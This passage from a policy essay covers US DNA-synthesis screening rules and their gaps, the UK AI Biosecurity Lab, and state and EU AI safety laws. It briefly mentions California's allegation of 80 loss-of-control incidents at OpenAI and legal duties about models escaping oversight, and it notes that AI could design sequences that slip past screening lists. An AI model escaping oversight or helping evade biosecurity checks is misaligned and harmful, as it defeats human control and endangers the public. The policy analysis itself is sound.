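Checks on orders for synthetic DNA are one such defence, because they work whichever AI model a person has used. Laboratories can order DNA from specialist companies or make it themselves on a benchtop machine. Many suppliers already compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check their customers. Jason Gammack, who runs one of these suppliers, calls this screening largely an honour system. He writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that careful companies pay for the checks and can lose orders to companies that skip them.

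On November 5, 2026, the White House issued stricter rules. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal funding for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every order of at least 50 DNA letters with software verified by NIST, the federal standards agency. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse jobs that the software has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use.

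Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. A single researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

The biggest gap in the federal screening rules is that they don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant. Many suppliers may check everyone's orders anyway, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to do so.

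The rules have other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that someone could spread an order across several suppliers, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules apply only in the United States, that they don't cover older benchtop machines, and that people can alter an organism without ordering its DNA. NIST also has a lot of work to do in a short time without guaranteed funding. AI could make the checks less reliable by designing sequences that keep a dangerous function but look unlike anything on the lists.

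Drew Endy, the Stanford biologist who doubts that chatbots have added much to biological risk, still considers the move from voluntary to verified checks real progress. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI want Congress to go further and make screening compulsory for all suppliers. Two bills before Congress could do this. The experts who thought safeguards could remove most of the extra risk from AI had assumed that checks would be compulsory, so the November rules alone don't justify the same confidence.

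Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that a law covering the whole American market might also lead foreign companies to adopt the checks, even without a treaty, so they can keep selling to Americans. The UK, the EU and New Zealand are working on rules of their own.

The UK has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times describes as the first of its kind. The lab will use AI to speed up work on diseases, medicines and vaccines, and study how to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research and plans to provide access to its models.

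The lab could provide some of the missing evidence about what AI adds in a real laboratory. But it can't stop anyone from misusing a model, and new vaccines would still need testing and manufacturing. Up to two thirds of its money would come from companies whose products it has to assess, so its independence will depend on who controls the research and whether it can publish unwelcome results.

### What the law requires

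California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. According to the text METR quotes, the framework must explain how the company defines thresholds for catastrophic risk and decides whether a model has reached them. The company must also describe its safeguards and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

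The law therefore turns a company's promises into legal duties, but largely lets the company choose what to promise. A company could be fined for breaking its own rule on pausing, but it can avoid the fine by publicly removing the rule first. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, though the law may or may not have influenced that decision.

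California has also sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, ITPro reports.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonised rules on transparency and accountability.

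The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring a company to stop developing or selling a model. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. Each company makes the first judgement about whether its model's risks are acceptable, and it may continue developing or selling the model only if it decides they are. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

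For automated AI research, it matters whether these laws cover models that a company uses only internally. California's law covers them to some extent. A company's framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model escapes oversight, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. New York amended its act to follow California's closely, so it probably covers internal use similarly. The EU's AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market. A developer that has signed the code must assess a model during development if it plans to release the model, but a model that it keeps purely for its own research may fall outside the rules.
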